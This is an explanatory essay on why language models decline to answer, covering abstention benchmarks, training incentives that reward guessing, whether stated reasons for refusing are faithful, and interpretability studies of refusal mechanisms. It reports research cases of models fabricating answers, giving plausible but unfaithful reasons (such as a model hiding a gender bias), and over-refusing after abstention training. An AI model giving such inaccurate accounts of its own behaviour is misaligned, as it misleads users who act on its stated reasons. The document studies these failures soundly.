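# Should an AI explain why it does not know, and can the explanation be faithful?

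## What a model does when it says it does not know

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A model usually answers the question it is given, but sometimes it declines. It often adds a reason, such as that the question is ambiguous, the sources disagree, or the event is too recent. The reason appears to explain why the model declined, but it may not be what actually caused it to decline.

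Suppose a user asks when the county rebuilt a small stone bridge, and the model replies that it cannot give a year because the records conflict. This is an abstention, the general term for withholding an answer on any grounds. It is also an epistemic refusal, because the grounds are that the model does not know the answer or cannot establish it. The clause about the records is the stated reason. If the model had written only "I don't know", its reply would have been a bare refusal.

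A model that withholds instructions for making a bomb also abstains, but it does so for safety reasons and may well have the information. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, groups such cases under human values, separately from questions that nobody could answer as posed and questions on which the model lacks confidence. A hedged answer ("probably 1891, though I am not certain") differs from all of these because it still gives the user a year.

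The line between hedging and abstaining is not sharp. Wen and colleagues call it partial abstention when a reply declines to answer and then guesses anyway. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of test questions, counts a reply as an abstention if it refrains from answering directly, including by voicing uncertainty or caveats. Two benchmarks can therefore report different abstention rates for the same replies.

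### The grounds a refusal can cite

The main grounds for an epistemic refusal are these:

| Ground | A question that invites it |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | "How far is it to Springfield?", with no state and no starting point |
| False premise | "Why did Einstein turn down the Nobel Prize?" (he accepted it) |
| Nobody knows | "What did Shakespeare eat on his tenth birthday?" |
| Conflicting sources | "When did the county rebuild the bridge?", where a plaque gives 1887 and a parish history 1891 |
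| Missing knowledge | The birthday of a little-known person, which a few web pages do record |
| Too hard | "What does this encrypted message say?", without the key |
| No tool or access | "When is my first meeting tomorrow?", when the model cannot open the calendar |
| Events after the training data end | "Who won last night's match?", when the model cannot search the web |

Ambiguity, a false premise and a fact that nobody knows are question-side reasons, because a better model would face the same obstacle. Missing knowledge, excessive difficulty, a missing tool and training data that ends too early are model-side reasons. Conflicting sources are closer to question-side reasons, and Wen and colleagues classify them that way.

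The grounds for saying "I don't know" overlap, and it can take care to tell them apart. Kirichenko and colleagues ask whether more detail would make the question answerable. If an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, a model can calculate the dose once it has the dog's weight, but no added detail would let it work out what Shakespeare ate at a particular meal.

Many systems that decline to answer do not internally distinguish between reasons for declining. As *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) points out, the dominant method estimates only the uncertainty of the model's generated answer and rejects the answer when that uncertainty is too high. This method cannot distinguish a question the model would get wrong from one that nobody should answer as posed. If the reply then cites a false premise or a gap in the model's knowledge, something other than the uncertainty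 estimate must have determined which reason it gave.

### How training teaches guessing and declining

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run huge amounts of text through the model and adjust it to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. The text does not label statements as true or false. The model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so the model can only guess a birthday that did not appear in the text.

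*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a theorem about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence. It proves that a model's rate of false statements after pretraining is at least roughly twice its error rate on the simpler task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. For arbitrary facts, the rate is at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. The year a small bridge was rebuilt, which perhaps only one local history mentions, is such a fact. If one birthday in five occurs only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes error-free text and facts that are random and independent of each other, so it describes a tendency in newly pretrained models and does not predict the error rate of a finished product.

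After pretraining, developers train the model on examples of good replies, then use rewards to make high-scoring replies more likely. This later training could teach a model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's scoring methods encourage guessing instead. They compare the model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a blank. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

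A leaderboard that counts only right answers can rank a model higher even when it gets far more answers wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong.

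Penalizing wrong answers can make abstaining better than guessing. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. If the model's best guess is right with probability p, answering scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). When L = 0, as is usual, any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining on average. Guessing beats abstaining only when p is above 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3, and 90% for L = 9.

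Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with prompts that stated a penalty for wrong answers. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. The team also tested a safeguard that asks the model each question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, it reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% in Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who competes on accuracy therefore has a reason to leave it out. The experiment does not show how far accuracy scores have guided developers' decisions.

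Developers can also train models directly to abstain. Wen and colleagues describe one method in which researchers take the questions a model answered wrongly or without confidence, replace its answers with "I don't know", and train it on the result. Models decline more questions afterwards, but several studies in their survey found that they also declined questions they could have answered. Other researchers use rewards that rank an abstention above a wrong answer.

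The training method also shapes how a model words its refusal. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to output a fixed "I don't know" without a reason. *Abstain-R1* (2026) instead uses rewards to teach a small, 3-billion-parameter model to decline and then explain what prevents an answer. Its tests measure how well the explanation matches the flaw in the question, which may not be what made the model decline.

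Many recent models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and this can improve answers a good deal. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 replied directly and gave 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, went through the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1.

The evidence on abstention is less encouraging. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in the chain of thought, then made up the missing information and gave a definite answer anyway. A model's written doubts therefore do not reliably determine whether it declines to answer.

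### How often models decline when they should

*AbstentionBench* was the first broad study of how often models abstain when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Abstention rates ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical cases. Larger models did hardly better than small ones, and two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are out of date.

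More recent numbers come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions that the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly, rather than declining or answering in part, out of all those it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%.

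Other strong models of 2026 have done much worse. On the same company's test, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports a hallucination rate of 55% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports 50% for Claude Opus 5, up 14 points because the model answers more often when it is uncertain. The October version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the two groups of figures may not be strictly comparable, but that change is unlikely to explain a gap between 4% and 55%. A model that knows more is also not necessarily more likely to hold back when it doesn't know the answer. Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers, 68%, but is not among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates.

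A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining every question. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore measure whether models decline the questions they would get wrong. They run each model twice. It may decline questions in the first run but must answer those questions in the second, which shows how many it would have got right. From the two runs they estimate a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. When they changed the prompt to make five models more cautious, refusals rose steeply but the index changed little on average, which means the models were about as good as before at choosing which questions to decline.

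These tests of factual recall mostly concern missing knowledge. The 2026 evidence on faulty requests is bleaker. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models that accept images on 6,069 pictures, each paired with an instruction for a robot. The models declined 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was absent from the picture, but only 2.6% when the instruction could have meant more than one object. Within OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family, more reasoning effort made declining even rarer.

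*PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that do not exist, and finds that their behaviour on these questions is a good guide to their behaviour on questions about real but rare concepts.

### Four possible causes of one refusal

The model in the bridge example declined "because the records conflict". At least four things might have caused that refusal:

- The records do conflict. The model had two different years to go on, and would have given one if they had agreed.
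- The model does not recognise the bridge. Its training data barely mention it, and "the records conflict" is a likely enough phrase about any old local structure.
- The prompt offered "unknown" as an option. Without that option, the model would have produced a year.
- Training made wrong answers costly. Under a milder penalty, the same model would have learned to guess.

Each of these is an actual cause if removing it would have changed whether the model declined to answer, and several can be actual causes at once. The user reads the same sentence in every case. The records may conflict in all four cases, so checking the archive and confirming the conflict would not show that the conflict caused the model to decline.

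Whether a model should give a reason for not knowing depends partly on whether the reason can be faithful, meaning that it names what actually made the model decline, because people act on reasons. A user who reads that the records conflict may spend an afternoon comparing them. If the records agree and the model simply had no knowledge of the bridge, a web search would have settled the matter in a minute, and a bare "I don't know" would have left the user freer to try one. Software acts on reasons too. *EARS* (2026) argues that when a coordinating program hands tasks to several models, a model that stops must also report why, so that the coordinator can choose what to do next. If the reported reason is wrong, the coordinator will choose the wrong next step.

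## Faithful, accurate and plausible reasons

A reason is accurate when it is true of the question or the model, so "the records conflict" is accurate if the plaque on the bridge gives 1887 and the parish history gives 1891. It is not faithful if the model would have declined to answer even had the records agreed. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, which can happen whether or not it is faithful.

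Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either property without the other, and accuracy can come apart from both:

| Stated reason | What happened | Accurate | Faithful | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
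| "The records conflict" | They do, and the model would have given a year if they had agreed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The records conflict" | They do, but the model declined because it did not recognise the bridge | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The records conflict" | They agree, and the model declined because it did not recognise the bridge | No | No | Yes |
| "The records conflict" | They agree, but the model misread one of the years and declined because of the mismatch | No | Nearly | Yes |
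| A printout of every number inside the model | The numbers produced the refusal | Yes | Yes | No |

The printout adapts an example from *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* by Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024). They point out that a copy of all a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would be a perfectly faithful explanation that nobody could use. At the other extreme, asking people how they would answer a question and presenting their reasoning as the model's would give a highly plausible explanation that reveals nothing about the model.

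People cannot tell whether a reason is faithful by reading it more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful, they would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations improve users' decisions is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the right answers, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. A model's reasons for refusing could likewise help users without being faithful, if the model gave detailed reasons when no answer exists and vague ones when a web search would find the answer.

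An odd reason can still be faithful. If a model's stated reason for refusing to answer is a missing question mark, that reason may be wrong, or the missing mark may really have caused the refusal, even though it wouldn't stop a person from answering.

### The intervention test

To find out whether a stated reason is faithful, researchers can remove the supposed cause and see what the model does. For refusals, the simplest measure is:

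effect of a factor = abstention rate − abstention rate with that factor removed

The abstention rate here is the share of repeated runs in which the model declines to answer the same question. A stated reason is faithful if the factor given has a large effect on this rate, and complete if it includes every factor that does.

Suppose a user pastes both records into the prompt and asks the model to choose between 1887, 1891, 1901 and "unknown". The model usually chooses "unknown" and says that the records conflict. These figures are invented:

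| Version of the prompt | Refusals in 100 runs | Effect of what was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | |
| Both records give 1887 | 78 | 2 points |
| No "unknown" option | 20 | 60 points |

The conflict has almost no effect. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the 2-point difference could easily be chance. The "unknown" option has a large effect, although the model still writes that it cannot tell in 20 runs without it. The explanation "The records conflict" is therefore accurate but unfaithful. "I chose 'unknown' because you offered it" would be faithful, and complete if nothing else in the prompt mattered much.

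A model could make its reasons complete by citing everything in the prompt, but that explanation would be of little use. Lyu and colleagues list minimality, which means including as few factors as necessary, as a separate principle. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) combines completeness and minimality in one rule, that an explanation should mention a factor if and only if it changed the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes completeness part of faithfulness. It requires a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and how they relate to one another, but not to describe every internal computation.

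No natural cut-off separates a large effect from a small one. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a strict standard would rule out nearly every explanation. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) do this in *Walk the Talk?*. For each concept in a question, such as a job candidate's age, they measure how much the model's answers shift when they change only that concept, and how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two. They measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares whole distributions of answers, so it would also register a change in the answer from 1887 to 1891 that left the abstention rate unchanged.

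Their opening example shows why the experiment is necessary. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

The test depends on removing one thing at a time, which can be difficult. Deleting the parish history would end the conflict between the records but also leave the model with less evidence. Changing 1891 to 1887 is cleaner because it keeps both records. Lyu and colleagues add that removing part of a prompt can make it nonsensical, and the model may then behave differently because the text is strange.

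One safeguard is to also make an irrelevant edit and compare the results. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with small open models that chose between short profiles and then named something that a rejected profile lacked. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B's stated reason for rejecting a 1921 film was that the profile did not mention the director's death. The model switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence that mentioned one, but kept its original choice when he added an unrelated sentence of similar length.

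Across about 380 such cases and three models, only the missing fact moved the choice to the edited profile in 25 cases, and only the unrelated sentence did in 7. This suggests that some of the stated reasons mattered, but the evidence is weak because three other models showed no clear difference (10 cases against 6). In a further run, the same unrelated sentence moved the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected profile than when he added it to one the model had not mentioned (36 against 9). Part of the apparent effect of a reason may therefore come simply from changing the text about the rejected profile.

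A different kind of test, simulatability, asks whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next.

### Hard cases for the definition

**Either of two causes may be enough on its own.** Suppose the records conflict and the user also asks for the month, which neither record gives. The model declines 80% of the time. It would decline 79% of the time if the records agreed, 79% if the user asked only for the year, and 5% if both obstacles were removed (these figures are also invented). Removing either obstacle alone lowers the rate by only 1 point, so the test would identify neither as a cause.

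Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this problem to the theory of causation behind such tests. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. But if Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, then the breaking depends on neither rock. It seems absurd to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle.

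Mueller's remedy is to remove factors in combination, but the number of tests grows quickly, and ten factors require 1,023. He also recommends adding factors. An experimenter could start with a prompt that the model answers, in which the records agree and the user wants only the year, then make the records conflict and change nothing else. If the model starts to decline, the conflict is sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same point about components inside a model. Removing components one at a time finds them all when the mechanism needs every one, and restoring them one at a time finds them all when any one is enough.

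This kind of redundancy occurs in language models. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found sets of connections in GPT-2 small, an early model, where removing one connection barely changed the output as long as another remained. These connections nearly always did the same job, so they probably act as backups for each other. In the bridge example, the definition of an actual cause has to apply to the two obstacles together, so a model that cites only the conflict gives a true but incomplete reason.

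If the model declines to answer because its training penalized wrong answers heavily, changing the prompt cannot remove that cause. The experimenter would have to train another copy of the model with a milder penalty and ask it the same question.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) compares models trained with different penalties for mistakes, and finds that the penalty can affect the reason a model gives for refusing as well as whether it refuses. In a sample of 44 refusals, models with low penalties mostly suggested they could solve the problem given more time, while models with a high penalty more often said the problem was truly difficult. The wording was similar whether refusing had avoided an error or the question was one that models with lower penalties often got right. The sample is small, but it suggests that "this is too hard" may partly reflect how the developers scored mistakes.

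Still, a penalty that applied to every question cannot explain why the model declined this one. It helps explain why the model declines instead of guessing when it is unsure, but not why it is unsure about a county bridge and not about London Bridge.

The cause of a refusal may have no ordinary name. For example, the internal pattern that triggers it might respond to a mixture of rural place names, old-fashioned spelling and years before 1900. The closest English explanation would be "I don't recognise this bridge", which would be slightly wrong. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that such mismatches are common because people and machines form different concepts. They cite a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The program may have relied on a general pattern that human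 players had not thought of and that nobody has yet identified.

They propose coining new words for machine concepts, detailed enough to be informative and general enough to reuse. That may help researchers, but a new word in a refusal would mean nothing to most users. They concede that a long description in plain English is also possible. For most purposes, the approximate sentence is probably good enough, as long as it predicts what the model does. In this case, the model should become more likely to answer if the user supplies some background on the bridge.

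**A reason can be right by luck.** A model might give the reason "the records conflict" whenever it declines a question about local history. Sometimes a conflict is the cause, and the reason is then faithful as defined here, but the model would have given the same reason if the cause had been different.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a self-report grounded if it causally depends on the state it describes, and warns that even accurate reports may be ungrounded. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) turns this into a test, in which changing the state should change the report. In the bridge example, the experimenter would make the records agree and look at the cases where the model still refuses to answer. If it still gives conflicting records as its reason, its earlier reason was accurate but did not depend on the conflict.

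Testing a model on many questions can also reveal whether its explanations are right only by luck. Cheah and colleagues sort each case by whether a factor changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it, then calculate the correlation between the two. A model that always cites a conflict scores zero, however often it is right. Learning to give grounded explanations may also take more training than learning the behaviour itself. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned a new behaviour well before they could report it faithfully.

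### Which cause an honest answer should name

Several answers to "why don't you know?" can be faithful at once, because a refusal has causes at different levels. In the example with invented figures, one cause is the "unknown" option in the prompt, which works through an internal state, perhaps a weak association between the bridge and any particular year. Another is the training that inclined the model to choose "unknown" in that state. Changing any of these might have led the model to give a year.

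"Because I lack the information" describes a model's internal state but does not fully explain why the model declined to answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) describes models that give a definite answer despite internal signs that the question is unanswerable, and calls this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. If a model can be in the same state and still answer, something else must also affect when it declines.

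The internal causes of a refusal may not match the usual list of reasons either. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) finds separate patterns of internal activity for faulty questions, missing knowledge and conflicts with human values, but strengthening or weakening one pattern also affects refusals of the other kinds. A refusal could therefore have more than one cause, and an explanation that names only one would be only partly faithful.

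The best level of explanation depends on what the user wants to compare. Someone who wonders why the model can date London Bridge but not this bridge needs to hear that the model has little information about it. Someone who wonders why the model did not guess needs to hear about the "unknown" option, or about training that discouraged guessing. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, observes that people seldom explain their own behaviour in terms of neurons, and that users of AI mainly need help deciding whether an output is right and what to do about it. This favours causes the user can act on, usually by pointing to something in the prompt or stating plainly what information is missing. Causes in training matter more to developers, who can change them.

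However, a reason can be easy to act on without being faithful. A user can act on "The records conflict", but in the example it had an effect of only 2 points. An honest reply would be closer to "I chose 'unknown' because it was one of the options, and without it I would probably have picked a year."

### Explaining ignorance and explaining a refusal

A user who asks "Why don't you know?" may want to know why the year is hard to establish for the bridge, or why the model declined to answer. As an answer to the first question, "the records conflict" is a claim about two documents, and anyone can check it by reading them. If it is given as an answer to the second, it is a claim about what caused the model's behaviour, which only an experiment on the model can settle.

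Claims about the world are much easier to check. Rastogi searched the profiles to test the models' claims that facts were missing, and found that about 32% of the specific claims were false because the profile did contain the fact. The tests of Abstain-R1 also check claims of this kind, because they cover the flaw in a question rather than the cause of the refusal.

Model-side reasons are harder to separate, because "I have no reliable information about this bridge" is about the model whether it explains the model's ignorance or its refusal to answer. As an explanation of ignorance, it is true if the model also fails other questions about the bridge. If it explains the refusal, it implies that the model will answer once the user supplies a reliable record. If the model still declines, missing information was not the whole cause.

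Sarkar argues that a self-explanation is simply more generated text, and so doubts that models can explain their own behaviour at all. He suggests that when a user asks a system to explain its output, the system should state that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the output, labelled as such. This suggestion does not depend on whether models have some access to their own reasons or only confabulate.

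A refusal can separate the two kinds of claim similarly. The model could write "I can't give a year. The plaque has 1887 and the parish history has 1891" instead of "I can't give a year because the records conflict." The user can check both dates, and they are just as useful if the "unknown" option made the model decline.

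## What happens inside a model when it declines

A faithful reason has to name something that made the model decline, so it helps to look at what happens inside the model. A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through layers that adjust them. These numbers are the model's activations. A direction is a pattern in the activations, in which some numbers rise and others fall in fixed proportions, and researchers can measure how strongly the pattern is present. If a direction reliably appears with something recognisable, such as the name of a famous athlete, they call it a feature. They can also steer the model by adding a direction to its activations as it runs, to see whether its behaviour changes.

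### A default of not answering

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is not a known athlete, and the model replied that it could not find a definitive record of him. Asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The researchers traced the difference to roughly these steps:

1. The chat format, in which a user asks and an assistant replies, activates a group of "can't answer" features whatever the question is.
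2. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. A well-known name also activates "known entity" features, which suppress both of the other groups.
4. If the suppression is strong enough, the model answers. Otherwise it begins to apologise.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* calls this a default refusal circuit. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. On this account, the model declines unless it recognises something, so it does not have to detect its own ignorance to decline.

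The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. Strengthening the known-entity features during the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When the researchers weakened those features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes began its reply with words like "Hypothetical".

The circuit can also misfire, because the model can recognise a name without knowing the fact the user wants. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-entity features, and when the researchers suppressed those features enough, the model declined instead.

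This explanation is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features by much more than the features' natural variation across the original prompts, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Still, it suggests a problem with the model's wording. "I could not find a definitive record" sounds like the result of a search, but the model had nothing to search. "I don't recognise this name" would have been closer to the cause.

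### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns to break a model's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature responded to "12 Angry Men" and another to the invented title "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown names across all four categories were in the middle layers.

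The team then asked the smaller chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made it decline nearly all of them, while steering with the known-entity feature made it decline slightly fewer than usual. The features came from a version of the model from before chat training, so chat training probably taught the model to use an existing recognition mechanism for declining questions.

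The unknown-entity feature also affects recall. To retrieve a fact about a name, the model uses attention heads, components that move information from one word to another. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the feature, these heads took less information from the name, even when the name was famous. The same feature may therefore help explain both why the model lacks an answer and why it declines to give one.

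They also asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given name. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering with the two features shifted its answer only slightly. A model's reports about whether it recognizes a name may therefore depend only weakly on the features that affect its refusals.

More recent work supports the link between familiarity and refusal. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested twelve models on 1,440 Polish names, 240 of them invented, and could use the activations to tell real names from invented ones in every model family. In Gemma-4-12B, steering with a familiarity direction in one layer could raise refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%, or lower refusals about unfamiliar ones from 73% to 0%, in which case the model fluently invented biographies.

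### Whether the model normally uses these features

Steering shows that a feature can change refusals, but it may push the feature far beyond the values it takes on ordinary text. Che and Li (2026) checked this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* for the features that Ferrando and colleagues had found. The original steering method raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the unknown-entity feature to a high value that still occurs naturally, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

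Che and Li also swapped values between matched questions. The Gemma model abstained 28 points more often on unknown names than on known ones. If a feature accounts for this gap, copying its value from an unknown-name question into a known-name question should make the model abstain more, and the reverse should make it abstain less. They tested the two published features and a broader direction, the average difference in activations between known and unknown names. They also tested the broader direction in Llama 3.1 8B, where the gap was 45 points.

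| What they copied | Share of the gap reproduced in known-name questions | Share of the gap removed from unknown-name questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Average direction, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Average direction, Llama | 89% | 7% |

None of the four single-feature results is clearly different from zero. The Llama result resembles the case of the two rocks and the bottle, because the direction is almost enough to make the model abstain, but the model abstains nearly as often without it, perhaps because other components compensate.

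This is good evidence against the idea that one feature causes refusals about unknown names, but much weaker evidence against recognition causing them. Che and Li changed the activations at only one word in one layer, and the relevant information may be spread over many words and layers. In a related test, they asked the model about video games and other items, using either a common or a rare name for each. The common name made the model more accurate. Copying all the activations at that point from the common-name prompt to the rare-name prompt reproduced the improvement, but copying only the known-entity feature did not. The explanation "I don't recognise this name" could therefore be faithful even if no single feature represents recognition.

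### Commit, then specify

Comparing epistemic refusals with safety refusals may show when the grounds for a refusal form. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of four prompts with nearly the same topic and wording. In each set, one prompt is about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, another is about something real but sensitive, and the other two are harmless, answerable versions of these. One template is a question about how to find a phone number, and only the person or organisation changes.

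The team tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, plus a copy of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal. They kept the 213 sets in which all six models declined the two prompts they should have declined and answered the other two. This makes the comparison clean but leaves out borderline questions, where a model's reasons might be harder to predict.

For each layer, they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and calculated two average shifts:

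knowledge shift = average of (activations for the unknowable prompt − activations for its answerable version)

safety shift = average of (activations for the sensitive prompt − activations for its harmless version)

They compared the shifts by their cosine, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the six models, the cosine peaked at between 0.70 and 0.79, a quarter to half of the way through the layers. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to 0, so the two kinds of refusal have much in common but are not the same.

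The part specific to knowledge refusals stayed near zero through most of the layers and grew sharply in the last few. Son and colleagues also checked which words each pattern made more likely in one of the Llama models. The shared part favoured "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two shifts favoured words such as "based" and "presently" in the knowledge direction, and "legal" and "privacy" in the safety direction. They call this process commit-then-specify, because the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

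Steering gave this some support. Adding either shift generally made the models decline more answerable prompts, though the effect was much stronger in Llama than in Gemma. In one worked example, adding the knowledge-specific part made the explanation focus more on missing information, and adding the safety-specific part made it focus more on safety. So the explanation in a refusal may depend partly on something other than what causes the refusal.

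The results do not establish that the model decides to refuse first and confabulates a reason afterwards. Each refused prompt differs from its answerable version mainly in what makes it unknowable or sensitive. The models refused one and answered the other, so that difference must have affected them by the time they committed to a response. It could have triggered the refusal early on, and the late layers could then have put it into words.

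There is also some evidence that the two kinds of refusal differ from the start. Son and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the safety pairs to tell refused prompts from answerable ones, and it sorted the knowledge pairs correctly 80% to 86% of the time. A classifier trained on the knowledge pairs sorted the safety pairs correctly only 58% to 63% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. This asymmetry was already present in the early layers, but if those layers treated both kinds of refusal alike, the two classifiers should have transferred about equally well.

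The late growth of the knowledge-specific part may also mostly reflect word choice. Son and colleagues defined that part by its form in the final layer, where the model is about to choose a word. They got similar results when they defined it in other layers, but the grounds might exist earlier in a form that no single direction captures.

The similarity of the two shifts also can't establish the order of events. Missing knowledge and danger could work through separate routes that both end by making "sorry" more likely, and the cosine between the shifts would still be high.

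A better test would copy mid-layer activations from a safety refusal into a matched knowledge refusal, using only values that occur naturally. If the stated reason then changed to safety, that would mean the middle layers already carry the reason for refusing. If the stated reason were still missing knowledge, the later layers would have to be getting it from somewhere else, perhaps by attending to the prompt again. A reason that forms late can still be faithful if it depends on whatever triggered the refusal.

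Commit-then-specify also doesn't explain how a model chooses among epistemic grounds. It compares "I don't know" with "I shouldn't tell you", and the knowledge prompts mostly involve fictional or unsupported things. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) argues that questions with no possible answer, such as dividing by zero, should be treated separately from questions with missing evidence or a false premise, because models behave differently on them. A mechanism for declining one kind of question may not explain the others.

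### Detecting the problem and answering anyway

A model can still answer a question when it has clear internal signs that it does not know the answer. Brzezinka counted refusals in four of the twelve models and found that three never declined in 1,600 answers each, although their activations distinguished real from invented names. The fourth, Gemma-4-12B, refused in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of its answers about real cities. Brzezinka describes this as a policy of caution about biographies on top of the familiarity signal. If the model says it declined because it did not recognise a writer's name, that may be true, but the explanation is incomplete because the model would probably have answered a question about an equally obscure town.

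Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found an even wider gap in Gemma 2 2B. From the fifth layer on, a simple classifier could perfectly separate questions about real things from questions about invented things, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. The direction they used to detect invented names was nearly perpendicular to the one that produced refusals, with a cosine of 0.12. In four models, the cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

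Llama 3.2 1B declined every question about an invented name even though its cosine was 0.20, which counts against the obvious explanation that the detection signal points the wrong way to affect refusals. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine does not predict whether a model will act on what it detects. They also built two detectors that both worked almost perfectly but were nearly perpendicular to each other, so there is no single "detection direction" from which to measure an angle. Most of their experiments used only 20 to 55 questions per condition, but the Llama result is still a reason not to read too much into angles, including the high cosines that Son and colleagues found.

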